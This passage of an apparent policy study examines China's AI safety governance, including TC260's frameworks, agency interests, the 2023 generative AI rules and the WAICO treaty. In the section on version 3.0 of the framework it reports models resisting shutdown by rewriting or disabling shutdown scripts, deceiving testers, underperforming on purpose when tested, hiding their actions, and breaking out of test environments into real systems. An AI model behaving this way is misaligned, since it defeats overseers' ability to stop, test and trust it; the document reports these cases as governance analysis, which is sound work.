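Suppose governments are drafting a rule requiring developers to test frontier models for their ability to help make biological weapons and withhold any model that fails. Maravia, an invented state, objects. Its minister says the rule should cover only models trained with more computing power than any Maravian firm has yet used, and that Maravia's own regulator should test Maravian models.

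The rule is an organizing principle, since it sets a duty but leaves the details of the tests open. Both of Maravia's points concern the rule's application, one about whom it should cover and the other about how it should be applied. The amended rule would still have force, because it would bind the leading developers in other countries, although for now it would not bind Maravia's. So far this is applicatory contestation, but the answer to the fourth question could change that. If a Maravian firm later crosses the limit and the regulator withholds a model that fails, the minister's objection was about application, as it appeared to be. If Maravia asks for a higher limit every time its firms come close, it is rejecting the rule while claiming to dispute only its application.

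The minister might instead have said that no state may ask another's companies to withhold a technology needed for development. That would have been validity contestation from the start, but Maravia would have rejected only the duty to withhold models. It could still accept that humans should stay in control of AI, and other governments could look for a different duty that serves the same end.

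## Loss of control and state security in China's safety frameworks

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is an official catalogue of AI risks and ways to reduce them. Its drafters published version 1.0 in September 2024 and have revised it every September since. All three versions warn that AI could escape human control. The 2026 version also objects to foreign export controls and commits to putting innovation first.

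National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, publishes the framework. For version 3.0 it brought in companies, research institutes, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice. They worked under the guidance of the CAC, the main regulator of online content and AI services. The agency that regulates what chatbots may tell the public therefore also oversaw the official text on loss of human control over AI.

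### From a scenario to a list of incidents

The wording on loss of control has changed with each version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares the first two versions. The third is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Version | What might happen, or has happened | New in this version |
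|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control | The scenario itself |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power | A principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" |
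| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models have refused to shut down, deceived testers and broken out of test environments. AI may also come to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control | Reported incidents, and a long treatment of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own |

The scenario in version 1.0 resembles those in Western papers on superintelligence. An expert commentary that the CAC posted on its website went further, describing the new principle in version 2.0 as a guard against risks to human survival.

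Version 3.0 is more concrete. According to TC260, some models kept working after users told them to stop, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised they were being tested and performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their isolated environments to raise their test scores and intruded into real systems outside. The framework names no company, but these break-outs fit the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust.

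The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), helps explain the change. CISS's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary from a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. In general use, it can mean that something no longer follows its rules or works as people intend, or that people can no longer steer and manage it. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 dealt mostly with people losing control of AI altogether. Version 3.0 keeps that risk but adds models that break their rules, even if an engineer could still shut them down. Regulators can test for rule-breaking today, but they cannot test for a struggle with a self-aware machine.

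### Export controls and shutdown refusal in the same class

The framework sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in AI models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks arise when people misuse AI, whether by mistake or with bad intent. Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes law scholar Wen Yuheng, who explains that version 1.0 covered only inherent and application risks, and that version 2.0 added derivative risks, such as harm to employment.

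In version 3.0, loss of control falls into all three classes of risk. A model that refuses to shut down is an inherent risk. An agent that launches an unrequested cyberattack to help it finish a legitimate task is an application risk. AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk. This division is useful because the framework sets out separate technical measures for each class, so a developer can look up the kind of failure it faces.

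TC260 also lists foreign supply restrictions among AI's inherent risks, the same class that includes a model refusing to shut down. It describes unnamed countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips, software and services. A developer without software updates might run a less secure system, but TC260 objects mainly to the barriers to development.

Officials make the same pairing in public remarks. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, named five AI risks at a press conference, according to a state television report reprinted in Taiyuan News's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang said that "extreme loss of control" called for high vigilance, and mentioned the agents that had attacked real systems. Wang also named "technological hegemony", which included export controls and the use of false test reports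 to smear other countries' models. If Chinese officials see a foreign safety test as a possible act of hostility, it will be hard to agree on an international duty to test models, however much both sides favour testing at home.

The framework's statement of principles gives development and safety equal weight, then calls innovation the "first priority". Chinese readers will recognise the phrase, because the Party has for two decades described development as its first priority in governing. The same sentence makes preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance, so it does not settle whether innovation or risk prevention takes precedence when they conflict. It ends by calling for the study of "consensus norms" for dealing with catastrophic AI risks.

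### What the drafters grafted and pruned

Of the four claims in the international package, the framework keeps the warning of catastrophe and makes it more specific. It also includes testing. Its principles are much weaker on the duty to stop. They call for timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" and for grading risks by the setting, the system's intelligence and the scale of its use, but none sets a point at which a developer must hold a model back. The framework also calls for studying consensus norms, which leaves the question of worldwide bans to future talks.

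The drafters combined what they kept with several existing sources. One was cybersecurity, the committee's own field, where regulators already knew how to grade risks, monitor systems and respond to emergencies. Another was Xi Jinping's language on AI. In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, and called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response (Xinhua, *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*, 2026). Two months later both passages appeared almost word for word in the framework's principle on loss of control, so a Chinese official who takes the risk seriously can now quote the head of state instead of a Californian laboratory.

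Scholars close to the Party have also grafted AI safety ideas onto Party concepts. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, drew on "bottom-line thinking", the Party's phrase for preparing for the worst case, to warn of an AI "Chernobyl accident". Weng's proposals included safety thresholds, planning for the worst outcome and backup systems. Weng has far less standing than the insider proponents in Acharya's cases, so the paper shows only that the argument can be made in the Party's terms.

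It is less certain that the norm came from abroad. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) appeared ten months after China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which fits Acharya's account. But TC260 presents it as a way to carry out China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and which already asked for AI to be controllable. "Controllable" is a broad term, though, and the more exotic details, such as self-replication and the pursuit of power, had circulated among AI safety researchers for years. The drafters probably took the scenario from that international literature and the demand for control from Chinese policy.

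### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so translators have to choose between them. In its own English names, TC260 uses "security" for the committee and "safety" for the framework. An English reader will therefore expect a text about accidents from a committee concerned with attackers, while a Chinese reader sees the same word in both names.

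The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that works on technological competition with China, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that this double meaning blurs the line between frontier risk, public safety and regime security. SCSP asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control over AI. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report from Beijing published in The Straits Times, offers one answer. It suggests that the official response to a rogue AI could be to shut it down, cut off the internet and detain the people responsible. On that view, a strong state is the safeguard, so anything that weakens it makes AI more dangerous.

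The link to the regime comes more from Xi's doctrine of "holistic national security" than from dictionary definitions. The doctrine covers fields from food to cyberspace, and its foundation is political security, which means above all the Party's hold on power. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, applied the doctrine to AI in an essay published in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026, the day before version 3.0 came out.

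Chen named six risks, beginning with political security (JRJ, 2026, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*, in Chinese). He wrote that, with more than 500 million people in China using AI products, hostile forces could cheaply mass-produce political rumours and fake recordings, "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (translation quoted in Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The other five risks were cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign monopolies on technology, disruption of social order, and changes in warfare. He singled out two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, when discussing cyberattacks, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China.

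Chen's six headings do not include loss of control, which Wang had featured prominently less than two weeks earlier. Two parts of the security apparatus therefore described AI risk quite differently in the same month. Chen also did not ask for slower development. In *2026*, Cowhig's (2026) English translation of the essay, Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". SCSP summarises his remedies as stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more technology made in China.

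Chinese officials do not always mean regime security when they use the word *anquan*. In July 2024 a major Party meeting, the Third Plenum, called for a system to supervise the *anquan* of AI. An analyst interviewed by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, pointed out that the phrase appeared in a passage on public safety and did not concern online content. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, said in the talk *AI Policy in China* that the official study guide to the plenum's resolution, which Xi helped to edit, treats the matter as one of both public safety and national security. The China Media Project's later essay *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) nevertheless warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. The texts support both readings, and a reader can tell which danger an official has in mind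 only from the context.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

China's binding rules for chatbots and image generators took effect in August 2023, before any of the frameworks existed. Services offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism and harmony, and must not incite people to undermine China's sovereignty or damage its image. Companies register their algorithms with the CAC for review before launch. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes that the main purpose of that review is to check that models obey China's censorship rules (Sacks 2026, *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, the Arabic edition of a Financial Times essay).

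These checks were in force about ten weeks before the Bletchley summit, so they are part of China's cognitive prior. The regulator was already checking models against a list before release when loss of control was added to it. Version 3.0 still reflects the older purpose of the checks, since it treats tricking a model into producing "illegal information" as a safety failure.

The rules also reflect concern for economic growth. The CAC loosened an earlier draft, limiting the rules to services open to the public and leaving out research and development (Teng, 2023). The legal translator Jeremy Daum wrote at the time that "many of the strictest controls now yield significantly to another factor", meaning innovation.

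That exemption matters more now than it did in 2023, because the break-outs that version 3.0 describes happened during testing, before or apart from any public release. China's firmest rules on AI services therefore do not cover the stage at which the framework's most alarming examples occurred.

### Which agencies want control and which want speed

In the United States, the main argument is between people who want to develop AI safely and people who want to develop it fast. SCSP thinks that the Chinese argument is between control and speed. Control here means the Party's command of information, data and social order, and speed means getting AI into use across the economy as well as building better models. Its account gives a rough map of the bodies involved:

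| Body | Main interest | Role in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of State Security | Control | Counters espionage and political threats |
| CAC | Control | Makes content rules, registers algorithms, assesses services, supervises TC260 |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Speed | Helps to carry out "AI+", the national plan for adopting AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Speed | Helps to carry out "AI+", but also shares in the rules on labelling AI content |
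| Local governments | Speed | Build computing centres and compete to show that they use AI |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research ethics | Helped to issue trial rules for ethics reviews |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier risk | Has its own framework of warning levels and red lines |

The "AI+" plan calls for more than 70 per cent of the relevant users to have adopted AI agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Officials who must meet these targets have a reason to resist any rule that delays a product. Companies subject to the CAC's agent rules therefore also face pressure from planners to help meet the adoption targets.

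The division is blurred, because even the agencies that want speed have a use for safety work when it makes products more reliable. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the industry ministry's research institute, CAICT, argues that AI can only keep growing if a "safety core" sits inside the "development flywheel". *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a common safety test for large models, to deal with problems such as data leaks and made-up answers. The agencies that want speed have less reason to care about dangers that would appear only in models that don't exist yet.

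Specialists in frontier risk work mainly at universities and at institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and SCSP judges that they have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Companies give them limited support. The developer DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. Chinese firms also worry more urgently about politically sensitive answers from their chatbots, which could lose them future business long before any model threatened a catastrophe.

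The specialists' concern seems to have spread further than their institutional weight would suggest. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, an American scholar of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

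### Sacks's objection, and whom the rules bind

In her November 2026 essay, Sacks disputes a claim she often hears from Western commentators, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party. She thinks Americans use this claim as an excuse to block new safeguards at home. She does not deny the role of state security, and she cites Chen's essay herself, but she argues that people who look only at the Party's interests miss several other things Chinese regulators are doing.

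Some of her evidence is about frontier risk. She points to the concern in version 3.0 about agents that resist shutdown, and to a September 2026 report linked to the CAC on losing control of superintelligent AI. The rest is about more ordinary harms. New rules on companion chatbots aim to prevent self-harm and suicide among users. Chinese technology companies told her that they were worried about complying, and some had removed their products from app stores. Chinese courts have sided with people who lost their jobs to AI. In a September ruling, the Supreme People's Court allowed the makers and sellers of AI systems to be held liable for harm to people or property.

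Sacks and SCSP disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that loss of control has a place in Chinese policy. They differ on how much weight it carries, and the best way to judge that is to look at what each policy text requires companies to do.

The frameworks are not binding. Wen said that version 3.0 is "not mandatory" but that regulators may follow it when they oversee AI products, which gives companies a reason to read it closely. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, suggested that the CAC was in no hurry to make more binding law after the 2023 rules and preferred to keep its influence through yearly updates to the framework.

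Guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued jointly in May 2026 name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. They require developers to become better at discovering, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In Acharya's terms, this is the best evidence of localization so far, because regulators have turned a warning into tasks for developers. Such guidelines are still weak instruments, however, because under Chinese administrative law only laws, regulations and formal departmental rules can create fines.

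China has no general AI law, though a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that work on one was speeding up. The closest equivalent is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, which legislators added in October 2025. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, the article commits the government to supporting AI research, supplying data and computing power, and strengthening risk monitoring. The newsletter's summary mentions no rule on what a developer must do when a model fails a test.

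Sacks is right that Chinese safety work goes well beyond protecting the Party, as the companion chatbot rules prove. But her examples with legal force concern self-harm, jobs and damages, while those about losing control of AI have little or no legal force. Suppose an agent disables its own shutdown script during a company's internal tests. The 2023 rules do not apply, because the public has no access to the agent. The framework and the May guidelines advise the company to be able to stop the agent, and a court could award damages if the agent went on to hurt someone. If the same company's public chatbot produced text that damaged China's image, the company would already have broken a binding rule.

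## Sovereignty and development in China's AI diplomacy

China's domestic regulators have added loss of control to their existing system of checks, while its diplomats talk mostly about who may make the rules for AI and who gets the technology. China put forward a set of principles in 2023, a UN resolution in 2024 and an action plan in 2025, all focused on those two questions. In July 2026, China and 28 other states signed a treaty to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

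### From cyber sovereignty to AI sovereignty

Most of the assumptions behind China's AI diplomacy come from three older ideas. The first is non-interference, which China wrote into a 1954 agreement with India and defended at the Bandung Conference a year later. The second is the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared a human right in 1986. Poorer countries can invoke it when richer ones hold back their growth. The most recent is cyber sovereignty, the claim that each state may run its part of the internet as it chooses.

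China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI’s Future*, a history highly critical of Beijing, traces cyber sovereignty to Chinese academics who debated "digital colonialism" between 1994 and 2005. In 2010 the State Council declared the internet inside China to be under Chinese sovereignty. In 2015 Xi Jinping extended the claim to every state, arguing that countries may "independently choose" how to develop and regulate the internet. Through agreements with China, Laos, Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Thailand, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates promised to respect cyber sovereignty in 2017, and fourteen African states accepted it in 2021.

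AI sovereignty extends the same claim to AI, so that each state may govern and develop the technology by its own laws and values without outside interference. The scholars Zhao Jun and Li Wanzhen defined it in 2020 as a country's right to regulate AI internally as it sees fit. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chipmaker Nvidia, has promoted "sovereign AI" in a different sense, as a country's ability to build its own AI infrastructure while protecting its culture and language. Chinese writers also adopted that meaning and warned that a country without such infrastructure risks "digital colonization".

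Sovereignty over AI covers both a right and a capability. Zambia has the right, like any other state, but it needs chips, data and engineers from abroad to gain the capability. China's diplomats claim the right for all states and offer to help them build the capability.

*Shaping AI's Future*, a study of China's role in global AI governance, describes how the country gave up Deng Xiaoping's maxim of keeping a low profile and never claiming leadership. After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese strategists argued that passivity left China living under rules the West had made. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund were decades old and hard to change, but AI had hardly any international rules yet. China saw an opening and wanted to write AI norms as well as adapt them, unlike the Southeast Asian governments in Acharya's cases.

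### What China asked for between 2023 and 2025

Sovereignty and development first appeared in China's AI diplomacy as minor points in a paper on AI ethics, which China submitted at the UN in Geneva in November 2022. Huang writes in *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* that an American organisation could have written most of the paper. China's own additions were a call for regulation suited to "national conditions" and a complaint about countries that obstruct other countries' technology.

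Both points became central a year later. On 18 October 2023 Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly unanimously adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they lack. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang unveiled the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at a conference in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published both the initiative and the action plan.

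| | Initiative (2023) | Resolution (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fifth of eleven points: testing according to risk, and lasting human control of AI | AI development should be human-centred | Tenth of thirteen points: risk assessment, testing, shared warnings and emergency response |
| Sovereignty | Second point: suppliers obey local law, and nobody uses AI to interfere in another state | Linked to AI and sustainable development | One of six guiding principles, repeated in the eleventh point |
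| Access to technology | Fourth point: equal rights to develop AI, open source, no supply barriers | Main subject: closing gaps between and within countries | Points 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12: fewer barriers, infrastructure, open source, data and training |
| Duties on developers | Make AI explainable, predictable and controllable | None that binds them | None by name, though companies are "encouraged" to hold dialogues |

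The content of a diplomatic list is more informative than its order, which is weak evidence of importance because drafters often open with uncontroversial material. The Initiative and the Action Plan both warn of serious risks and call for tests, but neither specifies what should happen when a model fails one. Of the four claims in the international package, China's diplomats kept the warning and the testing in general form and left out the duty to stop.

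The Initiative comes closest to a ban in its sentences that begin "We oppose". These cover using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries, forming exclusive groups to obstruct others' AI development, disrupting the supply chain, and stealing personal data. Apart from the last, these prohibitions mostly protect states from other states, and none of them covers a model that copies itself or resists shutdown.

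China asked more of AI developers in its 2023 Initiative than in its 2025 Action Plan. The Initiative says "R&D entities" should ensure that AI stays under human control, a duty that would cover the makers of frontier models. The Action Plan's safety point begins each request with "We need to" and does not say who is responsible. The plan mentions controllability only in its introduction. Two months after the Action Plan, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of its domestic framework, so the change does not show that Chinese officials had lost interest in the danger. They may have written the Action Plan for countries that have no frontier developers and want electricity, data centres and training.

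The Action Plan is also milder about technology barriers. It calls for governments to reduce and remove them but does not attack "unilateral coercive measures" as the Initiative does. It limits the promise of open exchange to "non-sensitive technology resources", so each government, including China's, can decide what is sensitive.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

The United States had sponsored its own General Assembly resolution in March 2024. AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* summarises it as an effort to bridge digital divides and promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, with an emphasis on human rights, data governance and regulatory frameworks. China's resolution has the same development goals, but JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) describes its particular aim as raising the technological capabilities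 of developing countries.

The United States supported the Chinese resolution, which more than 140 countries sponsored, and the two texts did not compete in the Assembly. The Chinese text also opens by reaffirming the UN Charter and recalling the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American measure "more general" and thanked the United States for its positive role, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

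Fu then criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The two governments could agree that poorer countries should have more AI, as long as the resolution did not address American restrictions on China. Such resolutions do not bind states or developers.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly settled the terms for two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. China had backed both in the Action Plan, which calls the UN the "main channel" for governing digital technology. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, took the opposite position at the Security Council, saying the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over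 AI.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. More than 1,500 submissions came in beforehand. Most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity-building. Secretary-General Guterres promoted a global fund for skills, data and affordable computing power.

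That split between governments and everyone else is among the best evidence that China is responding to governments' existing demand for capacity. But the UN could not meet much of that demand quickly. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, points out that neither new body can produce binding law and that no one at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. China held the signing ceremony for WAICO nine days after the Geneva meeting ended.

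### WAICO's aims and powers

Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, on the same day as the Action Plan. The 29 founding states signed its treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

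The treaty, which Magliveras analyses article by article, has four purposes: to make AI available to all, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing it, to narrow the gap in access, and to address AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. WAICO will match members that need AI products with members that supply them, help train people, encourage open-source development, and align national rules and technical standards. None of these functions gives WAICO the power to inspect a developer, test a model or stop a release.

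Aligning standards could still become important for safety. Members might agree on one set of tests and accept each other's results, and the Action Plan had already proposed platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments. Graylin and colleagues heard several people at the Shanghai conference call, unprompted, for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. WAICO could develop one if its members wanted it, but so far their governments have asked for other things.

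A Council of all WAICO members will make decisions, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum, so in an organisation of 38 members, 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision. Members will pay according to the Universal Postal Union's scale, which has a special class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also accept money from companies and other outsiders if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's aims. A member can leave with a year's notice.

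The signed treaty enters into force only after three countries ratify it. Magliveras worries that this threshold is so low that WAICO could start with only three members, two of which would make a quorum. China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026, Beijing Daily reported, and China was the first country to ratify it. Three days later, the foreign ministry was still describing preparations to set up the organisation, according to Xinhua.

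WAICO is not a UN agency, though its treaty commits it to promoting "convergence" with UN work on AI. This is a change from 2023, when the Initiative supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to build agreement inside WAICO first and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

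### Is WAICO norm subsidiarity?

Much of WAICO fits Acharya's account of weaker states making rules to protect their autonomy. Its founders invoke the UN Charter against powers they believe ignore it, as Asian and African leaders did at Bandung. They also had reason to want their own forum, since no African or Latin American leader had signed the Seoul Declaration.

Acharya's logic fits China less well, because China is one of the two leading AI powers. It proposed WAICO, will host it and was the first to ratify the treaty. China can plausibly say that it is protecting its autonomy from the United States, which restricts Chinese access to chips. Laos and Lesotho, however, have to consider their autonomy from both the United States and China. A small member that applied Acharya's logic consistently would use its vote in the Council to limit dependence on Chinese suppliers as well as American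 ones.

The Initiative gives such a member a useful principle: suppliers of AI must respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and "strictly abide by their laws". Basu's test case is a language model from a Chinese company that might automatically censor material about the right to protest, wherever people use it. If a member's constitution protects that speech, its government could object by citing the principle that China itself put forward.

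### Who joined, and whether Basu was right

Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese products and went to Chinese seminars, but had neither explicitly endorsed China's diplomatic push on AI nor backed its new institutions. This was true of WAICO at the time. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that before the signing, no country had formally announced that it would join.

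Two months later the part about institutions was out of date. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, and by November the foreign ministry counted 38. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37: sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Serbia and Georgia in Europe. Some, such as Cuba, Iran and Belarus, have long opposed Washington, but Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa are harder to dismiss on those grounds.

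The August list included no member of the European Union or of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, Japan, South Korea and Mexico. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and Egypt were also missing. Three of these, India, Egypt and the Emirates, belong to BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, even though some observers regard WAICO as a BRICS offshoot, according to Magliveras. Of the fifteen non-Western governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only China, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya had joined.

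Basu's broader finding, that developing countries have not accepted China's vision wholesale, holds up better. More than 140 countries sponsored the 2024 resolution. About 80 countries and UN bodies belong to a looser group on AI capacity-building that China chairs with Zambia. Only 38 countries have signed the WAICO treaty. Fewer countries join as the commitment grows, even though WAICO membership costs little and is easy to give up.

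Agreeing with China about sovereignty does not predict membership either. Of the six governments that promised to respect cyber sovereignty in 2017, only Laos and Serbia had joined by August. Basu had expected something like this, based on the history of the internet. Governments from Iran to India have adopted shutdowns and content blocking mostly for domestic reasons and without aligning with Beijing.

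### Three explanations of China's motives

Chinese officials present WAICO as an answer to demands for access and a vote. Xi said it responds to "the call of the Global South", and a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily complained that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. The complaint is fair, as the signatures at Seoul show. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that at the Shanghai conference Xi offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and other groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for thirty countries.

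These offers are useful but modest. Even if only the other 37 signatories received them, a thousand training places a year would come to about 27 per country. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. Each member's vote in the Council is a firmer gain.

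Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, suspects a different purpose. In the same collection, he argues that China's idea of sovereignty in practice means deference to state control of information. WAICO could spread that idea and make Chinese practice normal without issuing rules, by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks among governments. Basu makes a similar argument and adds that Washington has made this spread easier by leaving several international bodies that promote digital rights.

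Caster describes a plausible mechanism, but there is little evidence yet that it works through WAICO, which has not begun its programmes. The treaty's purposes and functions do not mention content control, and the governments most attracted to censorship also need the least training in it. If Chinese standards spread, Blablová expects them to do so through Chinese models and infrastructure rather than WAICO's documents.

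WAICO may also be a defence against American export controls, the explanation that best fits the wording of the Chinese texts. The complaint about obstructed technology appeared in the 2022 paper, became a full point in the Initiative and returns in the treaty as a call for a "non-discriminatory environment". Graylin and colleagues found that export controls and American blacklists were the main grievance at the Shanghai conference, well ahead of tariffs. But WAICO cannot lift the controls. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply much of the world's advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stayed out. At most, WAICO can make the controls diplomatically harder to maintain and widen the market for Chinese alternatives.

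The three explanations partly concern different countries. The demand for access explains why Kenya or Pakistan would sign, while export controls and the wish for influence explain why China would found an organisation. Graylin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think the critics are right about Beijing's intent, but that WAICO's agenda closely matches what the UN wants to do for poorer countries. They advise Western governments to take part as observers.

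China's export policy may soon conflict with its commitment to access. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026, the month of the signing, that the Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on exports of advanced AI models. If they impose these controls, members that joined WAICO for the technology could object by citing the sentence against supply barriers in China's Initiative.

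## People-centered AI and "AI for good" as a Chinese account of safety

Chinese diplomats rely on two phrases to explain what AI is for: *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), which they translate as "people-centered", and *zhineng xiang shan* (智能向善), or "AI for good". Both appear in the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen combined them in its theme a year later (Xu 2024, *Beijing set to tap AI potential, reduce risks*). They resemble the "human-centred AI" of European documents and the UN's "AI for Good" programme in wording and partly in meaning, but Chinese officials have their own ideas about who "the people" are and what counts as harming them.

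### "People-centered" from the classics to Hu Jintao

*Yi ren wei ben* literally means "take people as the root". The philosopher Li Cunshan, in *“人本”与“民本”* (2005), distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. When "people" is contrasted with gods, animals and objects, the phrase means that human beings have the highest value. Li's example is a story about Confucius, who heard that the stables had burned down and asked whether anyone was hurt, but not about the horses. When "people" is contrasted with the ruler, the word means the ruler's subjects, who are the root because the state rests on them. Classical writers mostly meant the second. According to the *Guanzi*, an ancient collection on statecraft, a king who wants to dominate others must start from the people, because the state is firm when they are in good order and in danger when they are not.

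This tradition placed heavy duties on rulers. Mencius ranked the people above the ruler, and Xunzi held that Heaven had set up rulers for the people's sake. But Li observes that classical thinkers wrote about government of the people and for the people, never by the people. He finds their ideas closer to economic and social rights than to civil and political ones. Li wanted China to move on to elections and checks on power, so a Chinese writer can use the phrase without endorsing rule from above.

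Fewsmith's *Promoting the Scientific Development Concept* describes how the Party leadership under Hu Jintao took up the phrase in October 2003. Hu used it to criticize officials for chasing GDP growth, which had encouraged false figures, dubious construction projects and neglect of the poorer inland provinces. Some officials resisted, and Zeng Qinghong, a senior leader close to Hu's predecessor, soon defended GDP as the best measure anyone had found.

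The Party now often uses a related slogan, *yi renmin wei zhongxin* (以人民为中心), which is also translated as "people-centered". *Ren* can mean any human being, while *renmin* means "the people" as a political body, in whose name the Party governs. Someone reading only the English can't tell which slogan an official used. In *中国式现代化视域下人工智能发展的价值旨归*, Lu and Zhang (2026), who work at a school of Marxism and a Party school, link the second slogan to "AI for good".

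### Where "AI for good" comes from
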